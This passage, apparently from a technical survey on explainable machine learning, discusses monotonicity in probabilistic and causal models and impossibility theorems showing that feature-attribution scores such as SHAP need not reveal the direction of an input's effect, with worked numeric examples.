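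The signs describe what one can infer from observing a variable, which may differ from what would happen if one changed it. Bolt, van der Gaag and Renooij (2003), in *Introducing Situational Influences in QPNs*, list symmetry among the properties of these networks: if A positively influences B, then B positively influences A. For example, a severe disease makes a worse symptom more likely, and seeing a worse symptom makes a severe disease more likely, but relieving the symptom doesn't cure the disease. A sign supports a claim about interventions only if the arrows run from causes to effects and one follows them in that direction. The equations of a structural causal model provide such arrows.

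### When plus meets minus

Liu and Wellman illustrate conflicting signs with a flu shot, which makes flu less likely but pain more likely. Both flu and pain reduce well-being, so the shot's effect on well-being is positive through flu (two minuses multiply to a plus) and negative through pain (a plus and a minus multiply to a minus). Adding the two paths gives a question mark, meaning the sign of the overall effect is undetermined. The shot's effect on anything that depends on well-being, such as a decision to see a doctor, is then undetermined too.

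A question mark can mean that the effect has no fixed direction, or only that the signs do not contain enough information to find it. In the second case, the full probability tables would give the direction, but Liu and Wellman prove that finding it from them is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work for every network. Their method uses numbers only where necessary, eliminating one variable at a time, recalculating the signs, and stopping as soon as the answer is clear. On random networks of ten variables that had a definite answer, it needed on average about 70 to 86 per cent of the eliminations required for a full calculation. The saving was greatest in networks with few arrows.

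Bolt and colleagues tried a different approach, giving an ambiguous arrow a sign for the current situation only. In their invented example, a training session makes fit people more likely to feel well and unfit people less likely:

| | Fit | Unfit |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| No training | 0.75 | 0.35 |

Let p be the probability that a person is fit. Training then changes the probability of feeling well by 0.15p − 0.30(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below two-thirds. Bolt and colleagues set p at 0.4, so the change is −0.12 and the sign in this situation is negative. The sign stays negative if new evidence makes fitness less likely, but it may flip if the evidence makes fitness more likely, and an algorithm without the numbers then has to return to a question mark, meaning the sign is ambiguous. In a companion paper from the same year, Bolt and colleagues point out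 that the sign becomes fixed once every variable causing the ambiguity has been observed, which here is only fitness.

A situational sign therefore averages over whatever remains unknown. It would mislead a fit person who didn't know that the minus sign came mostly from unfit people. Local monotone influence avoids this because it keeps fitness at the person's actual value.

### Why labels for a single case combine less well

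A reinforcement explanation labels each arrow for one input. These labels are weaker than Wellman's signs, but they keep part of the signs' guarantee along a single chain. Suppose that A supports B, B supports C, and A affects C only through B. Raising A leaves B at or above its present value. Because B supports C, no such change in B lowers C from its present value. The same reasoning applies to longer chains and to attacks, where two attacks combine into a support.

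However, the guarantee that at least one change has some effect can fail. Suppose an applicant gets one point for a letter of reference and one for a permanent job, and the lender approves anyone with two points. For an applicant with neither, the letter supports the number of points, because adding it raises the total from 0 to 1. The number of points supports approval, because setting it to 2 would get the loan. But the letter alone can't raise the total to 2, so it has no effect on the decision. Both links have a fixed direction in every case, so the problem arises even in a monotone model. A plus sign from Wellman's rules likewise means only that the effect is not negative.

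Parallel paths can reverse the direction. Let U be an input with values 0 and 1, let A = U and B = U, and let S = A + B − 3AB. A, B and S are all 0 when U = 0. From there, raising U raises A and B, and raising either A or B alone raises S to 1, so every arrow is a support. But raising U to 1 raises A and B together, and S falls to 1 + 1 − 3 = −1.

If we raise A first, S goes from 0 to 1, as the label on A indicates. Raising B then takes S from 1 to −1, because the label on B applied only while A was 0. Under Wellman's definition, the arrows from A and B to S would each get a question mark, because the direction of each effect depends on the other variable. If both arrows had a plus in every case, neither step could lower S. Signs can therefore be added across paths only when they hold everywhere, not just in a single case.

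Maiti, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Identification Under Monotonicity Constraints*, prove the corresponding result for structural causal models. They call a link monotone if the parent's influence has the same direction in every case. (They call this "local" monotonicity, where "local" refers to a variable and its parents rather than to a single input.) If the product of the signs along every path from Z to X is positive, raising Z never lowers X. If any path includes a link without a fixed direction, there is at least one model that fits the graph in which raising Z can lower X.

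### Checking whether a model is monotone

*Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks* (van der Gaag, Bodlaender and Feelders, 2004) shows that checking whether a network is monotone is very hard in general, even when all its probabilities are known. One pair of inputs in which the higher input gives the lower output is enough to prove that a network is not monotone, but the number of pairs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and even computing the output for one pair can be hard. The problem is complete for the complexity class coNP^PP, which combines these two difficulties. It is still coNP-complete for polytrees, which are networks with at most one route between any two variables. By contrast, an algorithm can check whether a classification tree is monotone in polynomial time.

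Van der Gaag and colleagues also distinguish two outputs that a network might report, the full probability distribution and the most likely value. Suppose that raising an input changes the probabilities of three ordered outcomes from 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40 to 0, 0.55 and 0.45. The distribution has shifted upwards, yet the most likely outcome has dropped from the third to the second. A classifier that reports only the most likely class could therefore return a lower class after its probabilities shift upwards, although this can't happen with only two classes.

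They propose a practical test that reads the sign of every arrow from the probability tables. It combines the signs across the network using an algorithm from Druzdzel and Henrion (1993), *Efficient Reasoning in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, which its developers also intended for generating explanations. Each variable's sign changes at most twice, so the calculation finishes quickly. Any direction the test finds is correct, but it sometimes finds none in a network that is monotone. In one example, an input lowers the output's probability if a hidden variable is true and raises it if the hidden variable is false. Nobody can observe that variable, and its probability always lies between 0.3 and 0.5, so the rise outweighs the fall, but the test still returns a question mark, meaning that it found no direction.

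The researchers applied the test to a network for staging cancer of the oesophagus, which was right for about 85 per cent of 156 patients. Medical knowledge implied that the network should be monotone in 21 of its 23 diagnostic results, and the test confirmed 19 of these. A closer look showed that the network violated the expected direction in the other two, which explained why it had staged one group of patients incorrectly. A failed check can therefore expose a mistake in the model if the experts are right about the direction.

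More recent work uses logic solvers to search for violations of monotonicity. *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks* (2024) describes a check on one feature while some other facts stay fixed. The solver looks for cases in which the predicted class falls and then rises, or rises and then falls, as the feature increases. Fixing some facts is useful because a direction may hold for one group of people but not for the whole population.

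### Explanations that become cheap

If a monotone classifier gives the lowest and highest inputs in a range the same decision, it must give every input between them that decision too. Once a classifier is known to be monotone, two tests can therefore replace a very large number. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, use this fact to find a sufficient set of features, meaning features whose present values guarantee the decision whatever the others are. The set is minimal, so no feature in it can be dropped without losing the guarantee. Amgoud and Cooper use "sufficient reason" differently, to mean new values that change the decision.

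The algorithm keeps two copies of the input, a lower one and an upper one. It takes the features in turn and frees each one by setting it to its minimum in the lower copy and its maximum in the upper copy. If the model still gives both copies the same decision, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the algorithm restores the feature's actual value in both copies and keeps the feature in the explanation.

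Suppose that a lender gives each applicant three scores from 0 to 3 and approves anyone whose scores add up to at least 5. For an applicant with scores (3, 3, 0), the algorithm runs as follows:

| Feature freed | Lower copy | Upper copy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score | (0, 3, 0): 3, refuse | (3, 3, 0): 6, approve | keep |
| Second score | (3, 0, 0): 3, refuse | (3, 3, 0): 6, approve | keep |
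| Third score | (3, 3, 0): 6, approve | (3, 3, 3): 9, approve | drop |

The first two scores are the explanation, because with 3 in each, the applicant gets the loan whatever the third score is. The algorithm finds this set with six calls to the classifier, two per feature, without using the classifier's internals. The explanation is correct, but the applicant can't learn from it that scores of 3 and 2 would also have been enough.

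The result can also depend on the order in which the algorithm examines the features. For an applicant with (3, 3, 3), any two scores guarantee approval, and the algorithm returns whichever two it examines last. Listing all such sets is much harder than finding one. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a monotone classifier with N features has more than N/2 of them. They list the sets with a logic solver, which they call once for each explanation and once more to confirm that none remain.

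A reversed version of the algorithm finds a minimal set of features whose change could alter the decision. It starts with every feature free and fixes them one at a time, freeing a feature again if fixing it gives the two copies the same decision. For the applicant with (3, 3, 0), it returns the second score alone, because lowering that score to 1 would reduce the total to 4.

The algorithm needs monotonicity, as the loan model from the first section shows. An applicant with an income of 1 and no debt scores 1 and is refused the loan, which requires a score of 2. Freeing income gives a score of 0 at the lowest income and 1 at the highest, so the model refuses the loan at both. From these two scores, the algorithm would classify income as irrelevant, even though an income of 2 would have been enough to get the loan.

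These sets are minimal but not always the smallest possible. El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks (2022), in *Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove that finding the fewest features whose change could alter the decision remains NP-complete for monotone networks built from step functions. Their proof encodes set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Each input feature includes or excludes one set, and the network outputs 1 only when the included sets cover the list. If every set starts excluded, the fewest features that must change to flip the output correspond to the smallest cover.

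Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, ask how many times one must run a monotone classifier to find the nearest counterfactual, which they define as the one that changes the fewest features. Let d be the number of features and Δ the number that must change. Let S be the classifier's sensitivity, which is the largest number of features, for any single input, that could each flip the decision alone. The number of runs then satisfies these bounds:

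| | Runs of the classifier |
|---|---|
| Trying all small changes | d^O(Δ) |
| Their algorithm | S^O(Δ) · log d |
| Minimum for any algorithm, in the worst case | S^Ω(Δ) + Ω(log d) |

The symbols O and Ω hide constants, so the formulas show how the number of model runs grows but don't give exact counts. The algorithm's advantage is greatest when there are many features but only a few could flip the decision for any one input. With 1,000 yes-or-no features and a counterfactual two changes away, trying every change to one or two features takes up to about 500,000 runs. In the three-score example, the sensitivity is 3, the same as the number of features, so the algorithm offers no advantage.

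The algorithm treats the classifier as a decision tree and works out only the branches it needs. If changing one feature flips the decision, the tree must test that feature on the path the original input follows, because otherwise the changed input would reach the same leaf. For a monotone classifier with low sensitivity, some tree has only short paths. The search then moves to nearby paths to look for counterfactuals that change more features.

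Blanc and colleagues also show that changing one feature at a time can take more model runs than necessary. Suppose that only one of the 1,000 features matters and it is currently off. Turning features on one by one may take 1,000 runs, while turning on half of the candidates at once and repeatedly halving the group takes about ten. But the counterfactual that changes the fewest features might still be useless as recourse, because even a single change can be impossible for the applicant to make.

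### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Monotonicity also helps people who have records of past decisions but can't rerun the system that made them. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) defines two scores for the effect of an attribute such as having a permanent job. The necessity score is the probability that an approved applicant with a permanent job would not have got the loan without one. The sufficiency score is the probability that a refused applicant without a permanent job would have got the loan with one. In one of the paper's examples from German credit data, an approved applicant's credit history has a necessity score of 53 per cent.

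Suppose that the lender approves 80 per cent of applicants with a permanent job and 50 per cent of those without. Suppose also that the two groups are alike in everything else that affects the decision. There are four possible kinds of applicant:

| With a permanent job | Without one | Share, if the job never hurts |
|---|---|---|
| approved | approved | 0.5 |
| approved | refused | 0.3 |
| refused | approved | 0 |
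| refused | refused | 0.2 |

Monotonicity sets the third share to zero, and the two approval rates then determine the other three. Of the 0.8 approved with a permanent job, 0.3 would lose the loan without it, so the necessity score is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Of the 0.5 refused without a permanent job, 0.3 would get the loan with it, so the sufficiency score is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

Without monotonicity, a permanent job might hurt as many as 20 per cent of applicants. In that case it would help 50 per cent instead of 30, and the approval rates would be unchanged. The data could then establish only that the necessity score lies between 0.375 and 0.625 and the sufficiency score between 0.6 and 1. A positive influence in Wellman's sense wouldn't narrow these ranges, because it requires only that 0.8 be at least as large as 0.5. The exact values depend on the stronger claim that no individual applicant would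 do worse with a permanent job.

The assumption that the groups are alike matters just as much. Galhotra and colleagues replace it with a weaker one, the backdoor criterion. Roughly, this means that the data include enough other variables to account for any common causes of the attribute and the decision. Suppose that age is such a variable, and that the approval rates are as follows:

| | Older | Younger | Overall |
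|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent job | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| No permanent job | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Two-thirds of the applicants with a permanent job are older, but only half of those without one are. The overall approval rates are still 0.8 and 0.5. If the applicants with permanent jobs had lacked them, the lender would have approved 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6 of them. The job therefore changed the outcome for 0.2 of this group, and the necessity score is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 instead of 0.375. The sufficiency score falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

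Neither assumption is easy to confirm from the records alone. When an attribute has no natural order, Galhotra and colleagues infer an order by comparing the algorithm's outputs. A higher approval rate for one value can show that the value usually helps, but it could still hurt some applicants. Someone who can rerun the lender's software could test directly whether it does, provided the attribute doesn't affect the other inputs.

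Maiti and colleagues extend these results to graphs with intermediate variables. In one of their examples, an applicant's sex affects a hiring decision both directly and through whether the applicant has a PhD. Observational data determine the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency in this example if and only if all three links are monotone.

Another question about the same graph is how sex affects hiring among people who have a PhD. Comparing men and women with PhDs leaves out the part of the effect that works through education, because some of the men might not have had a PhD if they had been women. Maiti and colleagues prove that the data determine the full effect if the link from sex to having a PhD is monotone. They also provide a general algorithm, M-ID, which takes a graph with signs, a counterfactual question and a description of the available data, and returns either a formula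 or a failure. Any formula it returns is correct if the graph and signs are, but the researchers leave open whether some other algorithm could answer every question that has an answer.

The researchers tested one formula on the effect of joining a 401(k), an American pension savings plan, on the total wealth of people who would join if eligible and not otherwise. They assumed monotonicity, meaning that eligibility never discourages anyone from joining. For the highest of four income groups, the standard estimate was strongly positive, although the true effect was slightly negative. The new formula came close to the true effect in all four groups. But these "true" effects came from a simulated model that the researchers had fitted to survey data using the same graph, so the test shows that the formula works when its assumptions hold but doesn't show whether they hold for real savers.

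### The cost of requiring a fixed direction

Developers can build monotonicity into a model. El Harzli and colleagues note that a neural network is monotone if none of its weights is negative and its activation functions never decrease. Developers can first reverse inputs that should lower the output, such as debt. But some real relationships have no fixed direction, and forcing one on them makes the model wrong about some cases.

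In the training example, suppose a developer requires that training never lower the predicted probability of feeling well. This changes nothing for fit people. For unfit people, the true probabilities are 0.05 with training and 0.35 without, which violates the requirement, so the best-fitting monotone model predicts the same probability whether or not they train. Since one person in ten trains, that probability is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.32, which is more than six times too high for unfit people who train.

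Overall accuracy barely changes. The mean squared error rises from 0.197 to 0.202, and a classifier that predicts well-being whenever the probability exceeds 0.5 makes the same predictions as before. Almost all the added error is in predictions for a small group. The statement "Training never lowers your predicted well-being" would be true of the model, but an unfit person who relied on it would be worse off. A good accuracy score is therefore weak evidence that a direction built into a model also holds in the world.

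When the expected direction is right, requiring the model to follow it may correct errors. The cancer network violated two directions that doctors expected, and it made mistakes on the patients concerned. Van der Gaag and colleagues did not build a monotone version, so their study does not measure how much the requirement would have improved accuracy. El Harzli and colleagues trained monotone networks on data about blogs and loan defaults, where only some features have an expected direction. They describe the performance as "acceptable", which doesn't show how it compares with that of an unrestricted network.

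A developer can also require a direction only for the features where they have good reason to expect one. Some of the explanations that are quick to compute for fully monotone models still work for this kind of model. If the algorithm of Marques-Silva and colleagues holds the features without a required direction at their present values, the classifier is monotone in the rest, and the set of features the algorithm finds still guarantees the decision. The set may be larger than necessary, because the algorithm never tests whether it could drop the features it held fixed.

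## Impossibility theorems: why attribution scores do not give a direction

A reader can rely on a direction when somebody has checked that the model is monotone or has built it to be. Most explanations come without such a check and are feature attributions for whatever model the lender or hospital uses. Sarpong and Commey point out that an attribution doesn't support the conclusion that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. Several theorems show that a positive score doesn't even guarantee that raising the input would raise the output, though readers easily assume it does.

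### One input

Suppose that a model has a single input, x. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the present output minus the average output over the baseline. With only one input there is nothing to divide, so the attribution must be

f(x) − E[f(X)],

where X is a random baseline input and E denotes the average. Every complete method gives this number. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that the same holds in a model with many inputs if only one of them affects the output, provided that the method gives zero to inputs without any effect. Their baseline is a single point, so the average is simply the output there.

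The formula doesn't involve the slope at x, so an input can have a positive attribution even though raising it would lower the output, as in the loan model. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives a medical example with several features. Raising one patient's age while keeping the other features fixed lowers the prediction, although a plot of SHAP values suggests that it would raise it.

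A parabola is enough to produce the conflict. Let f(x) = ax² − x, let the present input be x = 1, and suppose the baseline inputs average 0 and their squares average 0.6. The present output is a − 1 and the average output is 0.6a, so the attribution is 0.4a − 1. The slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1.

| a | Attribution, 0.4a − 1 | Slope, 2a − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.6 | +1 |
| 2 | −0.2 | +3 |
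| 3 | +0.2 | +5 |

The signs conflict whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5. For instance, at a = 1 the output is 0.6 below average, but any increase in x would raise it.

If a comes from a standard normal distribution, it falls between 0.5 and 2.5, where the attribution and the slope have opposite signs, about 30 per cent of the time. The signs agree in the other 70 per cent mostly because both are usually negative. The attribution is negative 99 per cent of the time and the slope 69 per cent, so always guessing "negative" would give the slope's sign correctly almost as often as the attribution does.

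Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result for models of the form axⁿ − x. For suitable baselines, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs with a probability between 25 and 50 per cent. How often the signs conflict depends heavily on the baseline. If every baseline input in the quadratic example were 0, the attribution would be a − 1, and the signs would conflict only for a between 0.5 and 1, which happens 15 per cent of the time.

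### The main theorem

When a model has several inputs, completeness fixes only the sum of their attributions. The main theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that methods that are also linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, cannot in general divide that sum in a way that shows the direction of each input's influence.

They treat reading an explanation as a statistical test between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near x. One might be that the score rises with income within one step of the applicant's present income, and the other that it falls. The user sees the attributions but not the model, and applies some rule, possibly involving a coin toss, to decide whether to report a fall. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it reports a fall when the score does fall. Its specificity is the probability that it doesn't report one when the score rises. Both refer to the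 model on which the rule does worst. A user who ignores the attributions and reports a fall with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. According to the theorem, no rule can do better:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The method is complete.
- The method is linear. The proof needs this only for models that add up a separate function of each input. Each input must then receive the attribution that its own function would receive alone.
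- The class of possible models is rich enough. For either description, it includes sums of one-input functions that fit the description near x and can follow any of various courses further away. Piecewise linear functions are enough, and neural networks can easily represent those.
- The baseline gives some probability to values outside the neighbourhood of x.

The proof keeps a model fixed near x and changes it far from x. For example, suppose a lender accepts incomes from 0 to 4, the baseline is uniform over that range, and an applicant has an income of 1. Each of the following six models is linear from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 4, and gives this applicant a score of 1.

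| Effect of income between 0 and 2 | Score at 0 | Score at 2 | Score at 4 | Average score | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| raises the score | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| raises the score | 0 | 2 | −4 | 0 | +1 |
| none | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| none | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 | +1 |
| lowers the score | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 | −1 |
| lowers the score | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +1 |

Attributions of −1 and +1 are each compatible with all three kinds of local behaviour. The two models in each pair differ only in their scores for incomes above 2, and that difference reverses the attribution's sign.

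More generally, suppose the baseline puts probability q on the region far from x. Lowering the model's average output in that region by c lowers the overall average by qc and raises the attribution by the same amount, so any attribution is possible for any local behaviour. For several inputs, we can build the model as a sum of such functions, one for each input, and linearity lets us adjust each attribution separately. We can therefore construct two models with opposite behaviour near x and identical attributions. A rule that reports a fall with probability p given those attributions does so for both models, so its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p.

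The argument also covers other questions about local behaviour. The two middle rows of the table show that the user can't even tell whether income has any effect near its present value. Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to recourse and to the search for spurious features, which a model uses although they have no real bearing on the answer.

An attribution of zero is also unreliable evidence that an input has no effect. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a model whose data all lie on a two-dimensional ring. One feature has a SHAP value of exactly zero at every point of the ring, although the model's output depends on that feature. The usual form of SHAP combines one data point's value for a feature with other data points' values for the rest, and many of these combinations lie off the ring.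 The paper chooses the model's outputs off the ring so that the feature's score cancels everywhere on it.

### Worst cases and ordinary models

Because sensitivity and specificity refer to the worst model, the theorem doesn't show how often signs mislead for the models people actually train. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects more sharply, arguing that Bilodeau and colleagues have shown only the unsurprising result that linear models can't accurately capture complex models with many linear pieces.

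That objection overlooks how simple the affected models can be. The models in the table have two pieces each, and the quadratic example is a single smooth curve. *Sum-of-Parts* itself presents negative results about attributions for what it calls extremely simple functions, so it gives no reason to trust attributions on simple models.

A better reason for doubt is that real outputs are often bounded, which limits how far the construction can move the attribution. This limit is small only when most of the baseline lies inside the neighbourhood of x. If the output is a probability between 0 and 1, and the baseline puts only 5 per cent of its weight outside the neighbourhood, changing the model there can move the attribution by at most 0.05. Such a neighbourhood is very large. For questions about modest changes to one applicant's income, most of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood, so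 the construction can still change the attribution substantially.

Bilodeau and colleagues answer the worst-case objection with their result on random coefficients and with experiments on trained models. The random-coefficient result shows that conflicts can be common in an ordinary family of functions, although training does not draw coefficients from a normal distribution. The theorem itself shows that completeness and linearity cannot guarantee a direction, so any such guarantee requires knowing something else about the model.

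### Removing an input and raising it

The counterfactuality principle in *Dimensions of Power* requires the sign of an attribution to show the effect of removing a feature. The paper examines power indices, formulas that measure each player's influence in a game and become attribution methods when the players are features. The Shapley value fails the principle in general, as it did for weighted arguments. So do the Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every combination of the other features, and the Owen value, which takes account of groups of features.

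One of the paper's counterexamples has three features. The output is 0 if none or all of them are present, and 1 otherwise. Removing any one feature from the full set raises the output from 0 to 1, so the principle requires a negative score for each. But the Banzhaf and Shapley values are both 0, because the gain from adding a feature to the empty set cancels the loss from adding it to the other two.

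All three indices satisfy the principle in strictly monotone games, where adding a feature to any set of other features raises the output. This kind of monotonicity concerns whether features are present, not how high their values are. Suppose a score rises linearly with income, and an applicant's income is below the baseline. The model is monotone in income, but the game isn't monotone, because replacing the baseline income with the applicant's lowers the score.

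An attribution can meet the principle without showing whether a small increase in the input would raise or lower the output. In the quadratic example with a = 1, removing the only input changes the output from 0 to the baseline average of 0.6. The attribution is therefore −0.6, which has the sign the principle requires, even though raising x would raise the output.

### What linear models and slopes still provide

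In a linear model, the attribution of an input xⱼ is its weight wⱼ times the difference between the input and its baseline average (xⱼ minus the average). A reader who knows whether xⱼ is above or below that average can work out the sign of wⱼ, which gives the direction of the input's influence. Without the baseline, the reader can't tell the direction from the attribution's sign, even in a linear model.

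Taimeskhanov and Garreau show how far this extends to models that are nearly linear. If a method is complete and linear and gives zero to inputs without any effect, its attributions for a smooth model equal each input's slope times its distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes in the model also change the attributions only moderately, the model's curvature limits the size of the remainder. In the quadratic example with a baseline of 0, slope times distance is 2a − 1 and the attribution is a − 1, so the remainder is −a. This remainder does not affect the sign when a is close to zero, but it reverses the sign when a is between 0.5 and 1. They extend the result to deep ReLU networks by first smoothing the sharp corners in the networks' outputs. However, this smoothing produces very large curvature, so the limit on the remainder guarantees little for such networks.

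Additive models, which add up one curve for each input, are another favourable case. The SHAP value of an input is the height of its curve at the current value minus the curve's average height. If two applicants have SHAP values of 0.3 and 0.5 for income, giving the first applicant the second's income would raise the score by 0.2. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* points out that, for these models, a plot of many people's SHAP values against an input shows the input's actual effect on the prediction. A single SHAP value gives only one point on that curve.

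The gradient, the list of slopes for all the inputs, is not a complete attribution, so the main theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues confirm that it gives the right direction for small enough changes. How small depends on how quickly the slope can change. If the slope at x is s, and it changes by at most β for each unit of the input, a step of size h changes the output by sh, with an error of at most βh²/2. The gradient therefore gives the right direction for every step smaller than 2|s|/β. In the quadratic example with a = 1, the slope is 1 and β is 2, so the guarantee covers steps smaller than 1. This limit is exact, because lowering x from 1 to 0 leaves the output unchanged.

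### When an explanation rules anything out

Readers seldom know β. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that without knowledge of this kind, a gradient provides no certain information about the model's predictions for other inputs.

Their measure starts from a class of models that represents what the recipient already knows, for example that the model is a decision tree. Learning the prediction for x narrows the class to F_predict, the models that make that prediction. Learning the explanation narrows it further to F_explain, the models that make the same prediction and also produce (or, for some methods, fit) the same explanation. Now draw a random sample S of other inputs, and consider every combination of predictions that the remaining models could make on S. The explanation is informative if, with a probability above zero,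 it excludes at least one combination that was possible before:

Pr(F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S) > 0.

The symbol ⊊ means that the set on the right contains everything in the set on the left, and more. An earlier version of the paper used Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels.

Excluding a single combination is a low bar, but two popular methods fail to clear it for many kinds of model:

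| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions; those with limited slopes; all polynomials | functions with limited slopes that can't change too quickly; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | decision trees of any depth; additive models built from such trees | decision trees up to a fixed depth |

Limiting a model's slope does not make its gradient a reliable guide to direction. Suppose a score equals income plus 0.001 × sin(5000 × income). The score never differs from income by more than 0.001, but its slope varies between −4 and +6. Where the slope is −4, almost any noticeable rise in income would still raise an applicant's score.

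The argument about SHAP is less obvious because SHAP also uses outputs far from x. The SHAP values at x depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with x. When features are continuous, a random sample of other people almost never includes such an input. A deep enough tree can put each person in the sample in a separate tiny leaf and give them any prediction without changing the SHAP values at x.

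This also applies to additive models, where SHAP correctly measures the height of each curve. If the curves can jump anywhere, their heights at one applicant's values don't determine their heights at other values. Günther and colleagues prove that no finite number of explanations solves this problem, and that similar limits apply to counterfactual explanations. Summaries of many SHAP values therefore need a further check before anyone infers a direction from them. *φ-Table* (2025) reports a feature's importance separately from its direction, and treats the direction as ambiguous if the estimate is weak, could be zero, or changes across resamples of the data.

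The results depend on a strict standard, because Günther and colleagues count an explanation as informative only if it rules something out with certainty. A gradient of −4 might make a general downward trend much more likely, but it would still count as uninformative if an upward trend remained possible. They leave such probabilistic evidence to future research. Even an informative explanation may be almost useless. A tree of depth 20 can have over a million leaves, and the proof that SHAP is informative for such trees uses a sample large enough to put at least one point in every leaf. Günther and colleagues therefore call informativeness necessary but not sufficient, and recommend that developers give recipients further facts with an explanation, such as how complex or stable the model is.

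### Recourse and stable explanations

Someone who wants a different decision needs only a direction in which to change their input, not a complete attribution. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) ask whether a method could provide at least that. They suppose that a person can change their input by at most a distance δ and wants a large enough improvement, such as a rise in the score of at least τ. A method is recourse sensitive if its attribution vector points towards such an improvement whenever one exists within distance δ. The vector may point in any direction that succeeds, and its length doesn't matter.

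They also consider robustness, which requires the arrow to change continuously with the input, so that similar people receive similar advice. They prove that, under mild conditions, there is always a continuous model for which no method can have both properties.

The function f(x) = x² illustrates the proof. Let δ = 1 and τ = 0.5. Moving right by one unit raises the output by 2x + 1, which is at least τ when x ≥ −0.25. Moving left by one unit raises it by at least τ when x ≤ 0.25. People below −0.25 must therefore receive a negative score and people above 0.25 a positive one. A continuous method must give a score of zero somewhere in between, but zero gives no direction, even though moving either way would succeed there. SmoothGrad, which averages the slope over random nearby points, gives 2x for this model, so it fails at x = 0.

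Integrated Gradients fails more broadly in another of their examples. For f(x) = e^(−x²) with a baseline of 0, it gives f(x) − 1, which is negative on both sides of the peak. A person who wants to lower the output therefore can't tell from the sign which way to move x. Far enough to the right of the peak, only moving further right helps, so reading the negative sign as "move left" is wrong there. Reading it as "raising x lowers the output" is wrong to the left of the peak, where the output rises with x.

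Fokkema and colleagues also found this problem in an automatic check of profile photos. The check accepts a photo if the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and of the background is large enough. For one rejected photo, the gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero, although darkening the background could have made the photo acceptable. LIME and SHAP gave no useful direction for that photo either.

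The conflict depends on what people can reach, as well as on the model. If τ is 2 instead of 0.5, moving right is enough only for x of at least 0.5, and moving left only for x of at most −0.5. People in between can't achieve the improvement, so any attribution is acceptable for them, and the continuous attribution 2x now gives the correct direction for everyone else. Fokkema and colleagues prove more generally that, when a person can change only one feature, a continuous method exists if and only if one can assign everyone with an option to "left", "right" or "no change needed" under two conditions. At least one point must always separate "left" from "right". The "no change needed" group may border on either of the others, but its boundary points must not belong to those groups.

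Fokkema and colleagues also prove that recourse and robustness are compatible if the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The nearest accepted input is then unique, and an arrow towards it changes continuously with the input. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but adding one quadratic feature may break it. Where the two goals conflict, they would give priority to recourse. They also suggest reporting all the successful directions instead of one, so the person at x = 0 would learn that moving left and moving right both work.

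A reinforcement explanation of the same model labels the input only at the ends of its range. If x can range from −1 to 1 and the output is x², the input supports the output at x = 1 and attacks it at x = −1. At every value in between, some increases and some decreases in x raise the output, so the input gets no label. This avoids a false direction but doesn't tell a person with one of those values which way to change x.

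### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. They prove a guarantee for Lipschitz models, whose output never changes by more than a fixed number L times the change in the input.

Suppose that a user wants to know whether changing one input by at most δ can affect the output. The user picks n random values between x − δ and x + δ, runs the model on each with the other inputs fixed, and reports an effect if any output differs from the present one. If the input has no effect in this range, the test never reports one, so its specificity is 1. Now suppose that some value in the range would change the output by at least ε. Every value within a distance of ε/L of that one must also change the output, at least slightly. Such values fill a length of at least ε/L in a range of length 2δ, so each query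 finds an effect with a probability of at least ε/(2Lδ). The sensitivity of the whole test is therefore at least

1 − (1 − ε/(2Lδ))ⁿ.

For L = 1, δ = 1 and ε = 0.2, this is 88 per cent after 20 queries and 99 per cent after 44. Ten evenly spaced queries, 0.2 apart on either side of x, would certainly find the effect. By contrast, no rule that uses only complete and linear attributions can guarantee that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.

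Evenly spaced queries can also test a direction. Suppose the user raises the input in steps of 0.2 and never gets an output below the current one. Any value between two queries is at most 0.1 from one of them, so no increase within the range can lower the output by more than 0.1. This establishes half of a local monotone influence, up to a known error and within a known distance. The user can establish the other half by testing decreases in the same way.

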